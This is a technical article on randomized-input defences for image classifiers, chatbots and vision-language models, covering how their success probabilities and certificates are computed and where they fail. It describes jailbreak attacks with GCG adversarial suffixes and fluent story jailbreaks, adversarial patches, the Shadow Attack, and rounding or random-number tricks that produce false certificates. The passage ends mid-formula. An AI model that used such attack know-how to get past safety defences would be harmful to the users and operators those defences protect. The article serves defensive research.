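# Probabilistic guarantees for randomized-input defences: what they assume and where they fail

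## How randomized-input defences work

A randomized-input defence is a wrapper around a machine-learning model, meant to stop attacks, which are inputs designed to make the model produce a wrong or harmful output. The wrapper makes several copies of each input, changes every copy at random, runs the model on all of them and combines the results into one answer. Researchers have built such wrappers for image classifiers, chatbots and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Papers on these defences often state a probability of success. To judge that number, a reader has to know which random event it refers to and which attacks it covers.

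### Adversarial inputs

The best-known attacks make changes that a person can barely see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the slight change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and the network then misclassified the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a faster method, which works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error, then moves every pixel a tiny step in that direction. In the standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the network labels a photograph a gibbon although it still looks like a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise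 defines an adversarial example as an input that looks natural and lies very close to a real one.

Attackers don't have to keep to that limit. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 classified the image as a banana with 97% confidence. When they laid a plainly visible printed sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The team had optimised the sticker's pattern over many pictures, at random positions, sizes and angles, so it works even if the attacker doesn't know the scene in advance.

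When the input is text, an attacker can add to the prompt. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a chatbot with ordinary safety training refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but begins to list materials when the request is followed by a short run of fused words and stray punctuation. An input that gets round safety training in this way is called a jailbreak, and the added string is an adversarial suffix. GCG, the best-known program for finding such suffixes, uses about 256,000 queries by default to produce one. Its suffixes worked in 98% of cases against undefended Vicuna and 51% against undefended Llama2.

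### The procedure

The various defences share five steps.

1. The wrapper draws N copies of the input and changes each one at random, independently of the others. The share of the input that it changes in each copy is the perturbation rate, p. (Robey and colleagues write q for it.)
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It classifies each output. An image classifier's output is already a label. For a chatbot, a judge (a program or a second model) marks each reply as a successful attack or not.
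4. It takes a vote over the N results.
5. It returns an answer that fits the vote.

The defences differ most in the last step, which turns the results into a single output. The smoothed image classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) returns the most frequent label, or abstains when the lead over the runner-up is too small to trust. SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues) returns a random reply from the majority, so if three replies out of ten comply with a harmful request, the user receives one of the other seven. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) first repairs each damaged copy, for instance by spell-checking or paraphrasing it. Its judge checks only whether the model accepted the request. If most replies accept, the wrapper answers the original question. Otherwise,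 it returns one of the refusals.

When N is even, the vote can tie. SmoothLLM treats a five-to-five split as a stopped attack. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of SmoothVLM, a defence for vision-language models, that follows the same rule, but its pseudocode treats a tie as a successful attack. Anyone who recomputes a figure for N = 10 should check which rule the software follows.

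The per-copy success probability, α, is the chance that a single copy of a given attacked input does not produce the attacker's output. The defence success probability, or DSP, is the chance that the combined output after the vote is not the one the attacker wants. With enough copies, the DSP is close to 1 if α is above one half and close to 0 if α is below one half.

### Ways of changing a copy

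| Change | What the wrapper does to a copy | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel value | Cohen and colleagues |
| Masking | Sets randomly chosen pixels to zero | Sun and colleagues |
| Character swap | Overwrites randomly chosen characters with random new ones | Robey and colleagues |
| Insertion | Adds a random character after each chosen one | Robey and colleagues |
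| Contiguous patch | Overwrites one unbroken run of characters with random ones | Robey and colleagues |
| Deletion | Removes randomly chosen words | Lin and colleagues |

The names of these operations vary between papers. In SmoothVLM, a "swap" shuffles the red, green and blue values inside a pixel, and the operation closest to a character swap is called "replace". A contiguous patch is applied by the defender and is unrelated to an adversarial patch like the toaster sticker. SmoothLLM and SmoothVLM apply the random change across the whole input because the defender does not know where the attack is or whether there is one.

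Random damage should hurt the attacker more than the honest user. An attacker's search stops at one string or pattern that works, and unless the attacker designs it to, the search doesn't favour strings whose near neighbours also work. Honest inputs can tolerate small changes. A question with a few typing errors is still the same question, and a grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random noise may "drown out" a small adversarial change, and the noise they add is much larger than the changes it protects against.

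When Robey and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in GCG suffixes, the share of attacks that worked fell below 1% for some kinds of change. (These were insertions and contiguous patches according to their main text, but swaps according to the figure caption.) Randomization also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with p = 5% and N = 20 lowered Llama2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 67% at the mildest noise setting to 44% at the strongest.

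The argument from slack has an obvious gap, because some attacks have slack too. The toaster sticker survives shifts and rotations because its makers trained it to. A jailbreak written as a story, in which a cast of experts answers every question, keeps its meaning after a few misprints. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM, with p = 10% and N = 10, against 100 such fluent jailbreaks on six openly available models. The average attack success rate rose from 13.33% without the defence to 15.17% with it. Four of the models had refused everything without the defence, so only two could show a benefit. Granite 4.1 improved from 56% to 49%, a difference well within chance, while Phi-4 got worse, from 24% to 38%. The Phi-4 rise passes a conventional significance test, but it is the largest of 30 comparisons and the team did not correct for their number,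 so it is weak evidence that the defence does harm. The evidence is much stronger that SmoothLLM gave no clear help against these attacks.

### Attack success rate, judge and threat model

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's output. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how those inputs were chosen. Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM on 300 attacked images that they had already confirmed fooled the undefended model, so their ASR started at 100%. Pratap and colleagues collected prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, without requiring that the prompts work, and their ASR started at 13.33%. An ASR of 5% under a defence would be a large improvement in the first setting and a modest one in the second.

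The count also depends on the judge. Some judges check for a fixed phrase, such as an opening that agrees to help. Others are language models with a written rubric, trained classifiers or human readers. Sun and colleagues use a language model to check whether the output means the same as the attacker's target text. Robey and colleagues found a typical judging error. When many characters were changed, the chatbot often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and several common judges score that harmless reply as a jailbreak. With few copies and p = 20%, the measured ASR could therefore be higher than at milder settings. Pratap and colleagues had three people check a subset of their automatic judge's labels, which gives some protection against such errors.

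In a defence for chatbots, the judge supplies the votes inside the wrapper and later decides whether the final answer counts as safe. The formula for SmoothLLM uses the same judge for both, so a harmful reply that the judge misses goes to the user and is counted as a successful defence.

A threat model states what an attacker may change, know and try. Cohen and colleagues let the attacker change any pixels in any way, provided the total change, measured as a straight-line distance, stays under a limit. A limit of 1.0 allows a change to one pixel across its full range of 255 steps, or to a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Sun and colleagues let the attacker put any content in a rectangle of limited size, anywhere in the image. They acknowledge that small changes spread over the whole image can still defeat SmoothVLM. Pratap and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts, does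 not know which defence is in place and has not tuned the prompts against it. Withstanding this attacker is an easy test, and passing it shows little about how a defence would fare against an attacker who has studied that defence.

### What the probability is about

"The defence works with probability 99%" can refer to at least four different random events.

A defence success probability (DSP) is usually calculated over the defence's own random draws. If the same attacked prompt is sent many times, the wrapper changes different characters each time, and the DSP is the share of runs in which the attack fails. Robey and colleagues define it this way. The figure applies only to that prompt, and another prompt may have a very different DSP.

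A chatbot usually adds its own randomness by drawing each next word from a weighted list of candidates, so it can refuse one copy of a prompt on one run and comply with the same copy on the next. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows for this random behaviour, but SmoothLLM assumes that each altered suffix either always works or always fails.

The attack success rate (ASR), by contrast, averages over the choice of test attacks. When 24 of 100 prompts succeed, the Wilson formula, which Pratap and colleagues use for their intervals, gives a 95% range of roughly 17% to 33%. That range accounts for the chance variation in drawing prompts at random from a pool of similar ones. Real attackers look for prompts that work and reuse them instead of drawing at random.

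Finally, finite sampling introduces error. Nobody can compute exactly how often a large network gives a certain label under noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image. They accept a chance of at most 0.1% that the procedure declares an image safe up to some limit when it is not. This is the confidence allowance, δ, though many papers, including theirs, call it α, which is easily confused with the per-copy success probability. It is the chance of a mistaken certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

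### Two kinds of guarantee

Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, provides one kind of guarantee, called a certificate. This is a proof that no change to a given image below a stated size limit can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The proof does not depend on how the network works inside, how the attacker found the change or what the attacker knew, but it does not cover changes beyond the limit.

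The other kind of guarantee covers attacks that the designers assume will break under random change. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the suffix being k-unstable, meaning it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. SmoothVLM's depends on a similar assumption about patches, with some exceptions allowed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that k-instability requires every string that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. The calculated DSP does not apply to attacks that behave differently. The two kinds of guarantee can't be told apart by the terms a paper uses, since Robey and colleagues also call their result a certificate, and the "guaranteed" defence of Lin and colleagues rests on a theorem that applies only once the per-copy success probability is high enough.

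## Checking a certificate that covers every attack of a bounded size

A certificate for a smoothed classifier relies on a limit to how quickly vote shares can change as the input changes. A label's vote share is the fraction of all possible noisy copies of an input that receive that label. If a label's vote share is 99% for a photograph, it must still be well over half for a slightly altered photograph, however the network works inside. The proof expresses how slight the alteration must be as a distance. Anyone who knows the noise level, the number of samples and the votes can recalculate this distance, which is worth doing because it depends heavily on all three.

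### The radius under Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is half the full range. The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud centred on x. When an attacker changes the image by v, the whole cloud moves by v, and the old and new clouds overlap. A noisy copy in the overlap could have come from either cloud, and the network classifies it the same way in both cases, so the votes at x give information about the votes at nearby images.

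The defender knows one fact about the network: at x, the top label A has a vote share of at least p_A. (This p_A has nothing to do with the perturbation rate p.) Now imagine an opponent who may design the network freely as long as that fact stays true, and who wants the move by v to cost A as many votes as possible. The opponent would give label A to points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. For a point x + z, the frequency in the new cloud divided by the frequency in the old one is

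exp( (v·z)/σ² − |v|²/(2σ²) ),

where |v| is the straight-line length of the change. The ratio depends only on how far z reaches in the direction of v. So the worst network divides the space of images with a flat wall at right angles to v, and gives label A to everything on the near side. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that no other design costs A more votes.

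What remains is a calculation along one line. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and let Φ⁻¹ turn a share back into a position. For A to hold the share p_A at x, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A change of length |v| brings the centre of the cloud that much closer to the wall, and the vote share of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |v|/σ ).

The share stays above one half as long as the centre is on the near side of the boundary, which means |v| must be less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

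With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the vote share, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. In the worst case, a change of length 0.5 lowers the vote share from 0.99 to about 0.91, a change of length 1.0 lowers it to about 0.63, and a change of length 1.16 ties the vote.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a network with a flat decision boundary can have the same vote shares and change its answer just beyond the certified radius. A real network may well withstand larger changes, but proving that requires knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

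The theorem holds for any network, but it seldom gives an ordinary network a useful radius. Noisy photographs look very different from the network's training images, so its votes under noise are spread across different labels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy degrades sharply when the base network has trained only on clean images. Certified accuracy is modest even when training includes noise. On ImageNet, the best classifiers of Cohen and colleagues gave a correct label with a radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images, at least 1.0 on 37%, and at least 3.0 on 12%.

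### Samples, abstention and δ

The certification procedure estimates the vote share in two steps. It first runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 by default, to guess the top label. Then it draws a fresh and much larger batch, 100,000 by default, and counts how often that label appears. It uses a fresh batch because the label may have led the first one partly by luck, so counting the same copies again would bias the estimate upward.

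The procedure uses the count to compute a lower bound on the vote share, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method. This method sets the bound to the share at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur with probability exactly δ, the allowed probability of error. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it substitutes the bound for p_A and returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

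The best possible case is easy to do by hand. If the true share is s, then n copies all agree with probability sⁿ. Setting sⁿ = δ gives a lower bound of δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.001 and 100,000 unanimous copies:

- 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931
- Φ⁻¹(0.999931) = 3.81, so the radius is about 3.8σ

For ten unanimous copies:

- 0.001^(1/10) = 0.5012
- Φ⁻¹(0.5012) = 0.003, so the radius is about 0.003σ

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on the vote share | Largest radius (δ = 0.001) |
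|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | none (abstains) |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, a rounded figure for the roughly 218,000 that their formula gives. With σ = 0.5, ten unanimous copies certify a distance of 0.0015. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is one step in one colour value, or 0.0039, so the certificate covers no attack. Ten copies per input is a common setting for chatbot defences such as SmoothLLM, but votes from so few runs can't support a guarantee of this kind.

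Sampling also reduces the certified radius when the votes are not unanimous. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.145, slightly below the 1.16 in the earlier example. With 990 of 1,000, the same proportion, the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

The allowance δ applies to each image separately. With δ = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten certificates whose lower bound is too high. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up a rival method with deterministic proofs, argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that a smaller δ takes significantly more samples. But reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples when votes are unanimous, because the bound then depends on log δ divided by n. When votes are not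 unanimous, it takes about 2.4 times as many. A mistaken bound also usually overstates the radius only slightly, and the extra region may contain no attack. The objection therefore holds only for users who can't accept any chance of error, and for everyone else the 100,000 runs are a bigger concern.

There are ways to save some of them. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often one looks at them. The procedure can then stop as soon as it knows whether an image is robust at a chosen radius, with the same statistical guarantee. Other savings come from the runner-up. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) assumes that every vote A does not get goes to a single rival. The full theorem uses an upper bound p_B on the strongest rival instead:

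R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

If A has 45% of the vote and no rival has more than 20%, the full formula gives a certified radius of 0.36σ, while the simplified one gives no certificate. However, the full formula requires the bounds on all the labels to hold at once, and the standard correction divides δ among every label, of which ImageNet has a thousand. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents a method that typically has to correct for only three to five labels.

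A certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, which would count infinitely many votes. The software that answers users counts a finite number, which can produce the wrong winner, so it abstains unless the lead passes a statistical test. With δ = 0.001, the software of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures when it used 100 copies, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate much higher while staying within the certified radius. In the example above, a change of length 1.0 could lower the vote share to 0.63. With two labels and 100 copies, a label needs at least 67 votes to pass the test, so the software would abstain more than three times in four. The certificate would still be true, because no wrong label would win the ideal vote, but the attack would have succeeded against a user who needs an answer.

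Papers often summarize results on a whole test set by the average certified radius, which can be misleading. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal classes, and each correct answer earns the maximum radius of 3.81σ. Its average is therefore 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. The average also depends on the number of samples. A curve of certified accuracy at each radius is harder to inflate in this way, because the classifier that always answers "cat" can never exceed 10% accuracy.

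### Hiding most of the image

The Gaussian certificate is suited to attacks that change many pixels slightly. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) covers attacks that change a few pixels completely. Each copy keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest, so the proof needs only counting.

Let the image have d pixels, let each copy keep m of them, and let the attacker change at most r, anywhere and in any way. Compare the clean image with the attacked one, using the same choice of kept pixels for both. If the kept set misses every attacked pixel, the two copies are identical, and the network votes the same way on both. Only when the kept set contains an attacked pixel can the votes differ. So the vote share of any label can change by at most the probability of such a meeting, which is

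Δ = 1 − C(d − r, m) / C(d, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the number of kept sets that avoid the attack divided by the number of all kept sets. The location of the attacked pixels does not enter the formula, because every set of r pixels is equally likely to escape a uniformly random choice. The defender doesn't have to guess where the attack is or assume that its pixels lie together.

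The main example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose each copy keeps 45 pixels and the attacker changes eight. The chance that the copy misses all eight is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62,

so a copy meets the attack with probability of about 0.38. To be sure of winning after the attack, the top label must have a vote share above 0.5 + 0.38, or about 0.88, beforehand. As with Gaussian noise, the defender puts a lower confidence bound in place of the true share.

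The formula limits the certificate in two ways. First, with 45 pixels kept, Δ passes one half at twelve attacked pixels, so even a unanimous vote certifies no more than eleven. Second, the copies must lose most of the image. A copy that keeps 90% of the pixels contains any given attacked pixel with probability 0.9, so Δ is already 0.9 for an attack on one pixel, and even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate. The 45-pixel copies have a perturbation rate of 94%. A defence that changes 5% or 10% of its input may do well in tests, but this proof can't certify it against even one altered position.

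Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the digit harder to classify. In Levine and Feizi's tests, keeping five pixels gave 32% accuracy. Keeping 45 gave 96.7%, with a median certificate of eight pixels, meaning that at least half of all test images were correctly labelled and had a certificate for eight pixels or more. Keeping 100 raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median to four. These certificates used 10,000 copies and a δ of 0.05, far looser than the usual 0.001, but a rerun with 100,000 copies at 0.001 left the median unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the best median was seven pixels, and accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels out of 50,176, and accuracy fell from 76% to 61%. An actual attack on the digit classifier had to alter a median of 31 pixels, roughly four times the median certificate of eight.

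Blanked parts of the input also need to be distinguishable from genuine ones. A method by Lee and colleagues replaces the dropped pixels with random values, so the network can't tell which pixels are genuine. Its median certificates were four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet, compared with eight and 16 for blanking. Swapping characters in a text defence has the same problem, since a random letter looks like one the user typed.

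### What the certificates leave out

Both proofs require the attack to lie in the stated set, the software to draw its random changes as the theorem describes, and the lower bound to be sound. The network's output for each copy must also not depend on earlier copies. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that a classifier which gives one label in its first million calls and another afterwards would receive false certificates. A service that caches answers, or changes its model between the test and the attack, breaks the same condition. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this among its limitations, because some users, such as those who run physics simulations, need the output of the original model.

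Many attackers make changes outside the set that a certificate covers. If the toaster sticker covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by 0.3 on average, the straight-line length of the change is at least 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26. The largest Gaussian certificate available from 100,000 samples at σ = 1 is 3.8. The sticker also alters 2,500 pixels, while the masking certificates on ImageNet cover a few dozen at most. (Masks that cover every possible patch location do better against stickers.) *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) adds the examples of rotations and shifts, which can be hard to notice although they change almost every pixel. Researchers have built certificates for some geometric changes, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them for vision-language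 models. That work covers only the picture and leaves the text of the prompt, where many attacks on chatbots arrive, to future research.

A second gap is that the certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change within the radius. The answer may still be wrong, and the image may already have been attacked. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a useless classifier that ignores its input and gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. Every image still receives a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ.

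An attacker can exploit the gap. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes the "Shadow Attack", which makes a change that is larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to see. The change moves the image deep inside the region of a wrong label, so the classifier returns that label with a large radius. The theorem still holds, because the change exceeded the radius certified for the original image, and the new certificate covers only images near the altered one. But a system that treats a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy input would trust these altered images.

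Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates today may amount to "security theater", and may even help attackers, who can use the radii to see where not to search. They propose a simple remedy for the second problem, which is to show the radii only to people with trusted access. The first is harder to dismiss. Certified accuracy in a research paper counts only correct answers, because the true labels are known. In use, nobody knows the true label of an incoming image, or whether the image was clean when it arrived, so the radius that comes with a live prediction is much weaker evidence than the same radius in a table of test results. Cullen and colleagues also note that a radius of 2 means little without the data, since all the images in a collection might lie within that distance of each other, or none might.

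### Many dimensions

A radius that is large in one measure of size can be tiny in another. The most common threat model for images limits the max-norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Changing each of d values by the same small amount gives a straight-line length of √d times that amount, so a Gaussian certificate's radius is divided by √d to convert it to the max-norm. An ImageNet picture has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The radius of 1.16 becomes 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step, while standard attacks in this threat model may change values by eight or sixteen brightness steps.

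A useful certificate would have to cover a change of eight steps in every value, which has a length of 12.2. Since 100,000 samples certify at most 3.81σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, noise at σ = 1 already reduced accuracy by a third.

Changing the noise distribution doesn't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value, and bounds the radius it can certify from the top two vote shares. In the max-norm, this limit shrinks with √d, just as the Gaussian certificate does. For vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about three times the Gaussian radius, so the best noise of this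 kind, at equal strength, could raise the certified radius from three quarters of a brightness step to at most a little over two. Uniform noise does worse. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the independence assumption and reaches much the same conclusion, that smoothing can do little better than the Gaussian radius divided by √d.

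These results apply to certificates that must hold for every possible network, so a method that inspects the network's weights can avoid them. Cohen and colleagues also offer a partial answer within smoothing, observing that a larger version of the same picture tolerates more noise. If a 56 × 56 image is enlarged to 224 × 224, sixteen pixels show what one did before, and averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter. So σ can be four times as large, which matches the growth in √d and cancels the loss when the extra pixels only add resolution. This doesn't help with existing images, on which the required noise is too strong.

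For straight-line distance, high dimension doesn't necessarily lower the limit on the radius that smoothing can certify. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on this radius, due to Wu and colleagues, of 5/√d times the distance that the noise typically moves an input. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that distance grows like σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension. The table of sample counts already implies a similar limit.

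### Rounding and random numbers

The proof assumes that two clouds of noisy copies overlap as they would if numbers had unlimited digits. Computers round numbers, so adding a random amount to a pixel value can produce only certain stored numbers, and which ones depends slightly on the pixel value. This effect is small for a single value but builds up over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Voráček and Hein estimate that a noisy copy of one picture may have a chance of only about 2 in 10 million of also being a possible copy of a close neighbour. A network that detects these rounding differences can vote one way on the first picture and another way on its neighbour, and the proof no longer applies.

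They built such a classifier to demonstrate the fault. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although a point 0.8 away received the other label. They extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a certified radius of 3 and an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They worry that a supplier could fraudulently pass an official robustness test with a model made for the purpose, much as some car makers cheated on emissions tests. In the ordinary networks they tried, they found no substantial difference between the faulty certificates and sound ones.

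The repaired procedure rounds every noisy copy to a fixed grid and draws the grid points directly, with exact arithmetic, from fair coin flips. When the same noise was reused for all pictures, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the unrepaired procedure. At σ = 0.25, the share of pictures certified at radius 0.5 fell from 60.2% to 60.0%. Because these losses are so small, there is no good reason to accept a certificate for images from the unrepaired procedure when the supplier of the model has an interest in the result.

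Deterministic proofs can also fail because of rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of linear models, whose certificates are mathematically exact, and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on details of the machine they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers. Every verifier they tested certified a false claim about the deployed network. A buyer who moves from smoothing to a deterministic method to avoid the 0.1% chance of error still needs to check whether the proof covers the arithmetic of the hardware in use.

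The source of randomness is another weak point. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker who can influence the random number generator can make smoothing issue certificates based on noise from the wrong distribution. One version of the attack alters a single bit in every 64. The paper finds existing standards for random number generators insufficient against this. The attack requires access to the software, which a supplier or an intruder may have but someone who can only submit images does not.

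### Cheaper certificates in 2026

The number of runs remains the main practical obstacle. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. The runs are independent, so an operator can spread them over many cards, and each card needs only enough memory for the model. But the total computation stays the same, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* still warns that it may be prohibitive for large networks.

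Recent methods are designed to avoid most of the runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces part of the sampling with an analytical approximation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses conformal calibration to turn the predictions into radii. Conformal calibration compares predictions with known answers on a set of examples, then adds a safety margin large enough that the results will be correct for a stated proportion of new examples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy" certificates that need little computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs.

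The savings change the meaning of δ. In Cohen and colleagues' method, δ applies to each image separately, even one that an attacker has picked. When the guarantee is an average over inputs, δ bounds how often certificates are wrong among inputs like those in the calibration set. This is a fair way to estimate a test score, but an attacker who can choose inputs may choose the ones whose certificates are wrong, and the stated rate gives no protection for those.

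## Recomputing a defence success probability

The guarantee for SmoothLLM takes two calculations. The first gives α, the per-copy success probability, and the second uses α to find the defence success probability (DSP) for a vote over N copies. The second calculation is ordinary probability theory and needs only mild conditions. Most of the doubt about a stated DSP comes from the assumption about how attacks break that is used to calculate α.

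### The assumption

Robey and colleagues consider a prompt that consists of a request G followed by an adversarial suffix S, and assume that the whole prompt jailbreaks the model. They call S k-unstable when the following holds for every string S′ of the same length:

G followed by S′ fails to jailbreak the model if and only if S′ differs from S in at least k positions.

The "if" half means that k or more changes always break the attack, and the "only if" half means that fewer than k never do. A guarantee needs only the "if" half, because if fewer than k changes sometimes break the attack, the true α is higher than the calculated one and the guarantee still holds.

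But the first half is very demanding. For a suffix of 95 characters and an alphabet of 100, about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ strings differ from the suffix in exactly five positions, and with k = 5 all of them have to fail. A single other working suffix of the same length that differs in k or more places would refute the assumption. Since attack programs can produce many suffixes for one request, probably few real suffixes are strictly k-unstable. The calculation can still hold, because it only requires randomly altered strings to fail, and a later refinement allows for exceptions with an error term, ε.

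### From one copy to a vote

SmoothLLM treats a prompt as a successful attack only if strictly more than half of the N replies are jailbreaks. So the defence wins when at least ⌈N/2⌉ copies fail to jailbreak the model, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The copies are independent and each fails with probability α, so the number of failures behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

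DSP = Σ C(N,t) αᵗ (1−α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

(The paper prints the upper limit as n, but it should be N.) The formula doesn't use k-instability and holds for any α, including a measured one.

Because a tie counts as a defence, an attack on two copies has to succeed on both, and the sum reduces to

DSP = 1 − (1−α)².

A defence whose single copies stop the attack only half the time has a DSP of 0.75 at N = 2. The gain comes entirely from counting ties as successes.

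The same rule makes the DSP alternately rise and fall as N grows. Adding a fourth copy always raises it, because the attack then needs three successes instead of two. Adding a fifth always lowers it, because the attack still needs three successes but has one more try. A comparison between settings is fair only if both values of N are odd or both are even.

Among odd values of N, extra copies raise the DSP when α is above one half and lower it when α is below. Among even values, extra copies can lower the DSP even when α is just above one half. Four copies beat two only if α exceeds 2/3. At α = 0.6, the DSP is 0.84 with two copies, 0.82 with four, 0.83 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. When α is clearly below one half, extra copies lower the DSP sharply. At α = 0.3, it falls from 0.51 with two copies to 0.05 with twenty.

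Robey and colleagues plot the DSP for k = 2, 5 and 8 and write that it rises with both N and the perturbation rate p. It rises with N only where α is high enough. An operator who adds copies after a poor result may make it worse, and should raise p instead, although that somewhat degrades the service for ordinary users.

### Counting the changed characters

Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix. In each copy, the wrapper picks M = ⌊pm⌋ different positions at random (pm rounded down) and overwrites each with a character drawn uniformly from an alphabet of v characters. Because of the rounding, a prompt of fewer than 20 characters isn't changed when p = 5%.

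The attack fails if at least k suffix characters end up different, which depends on two random events.

The first is how many of the M positions fall in the suffix. The wrapper can choose i positions from the suffix in C(m_S,i) ways and the remaining M−i from the rest of the prompt in C(m−m_S,M−i) ways, out of C(m,M) choices altogether. So the probability of exactly i is

C(m_S,i) × C(m−m_S,M−i) / C(m,M).

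This is the hypergeometric distribution. The counting is the same as for the blanked pixels in the masking certificates, so the position of the attack again makes no difference.

The second event is whether an overwritten character really changes. The new character may happen to be the old one, which has probability 1/v. So each of the i positions differs with probability (v−1)/v, and the number that differ, ℓ, is binomial. Adding up all the cases with ℓ ≥ k gives

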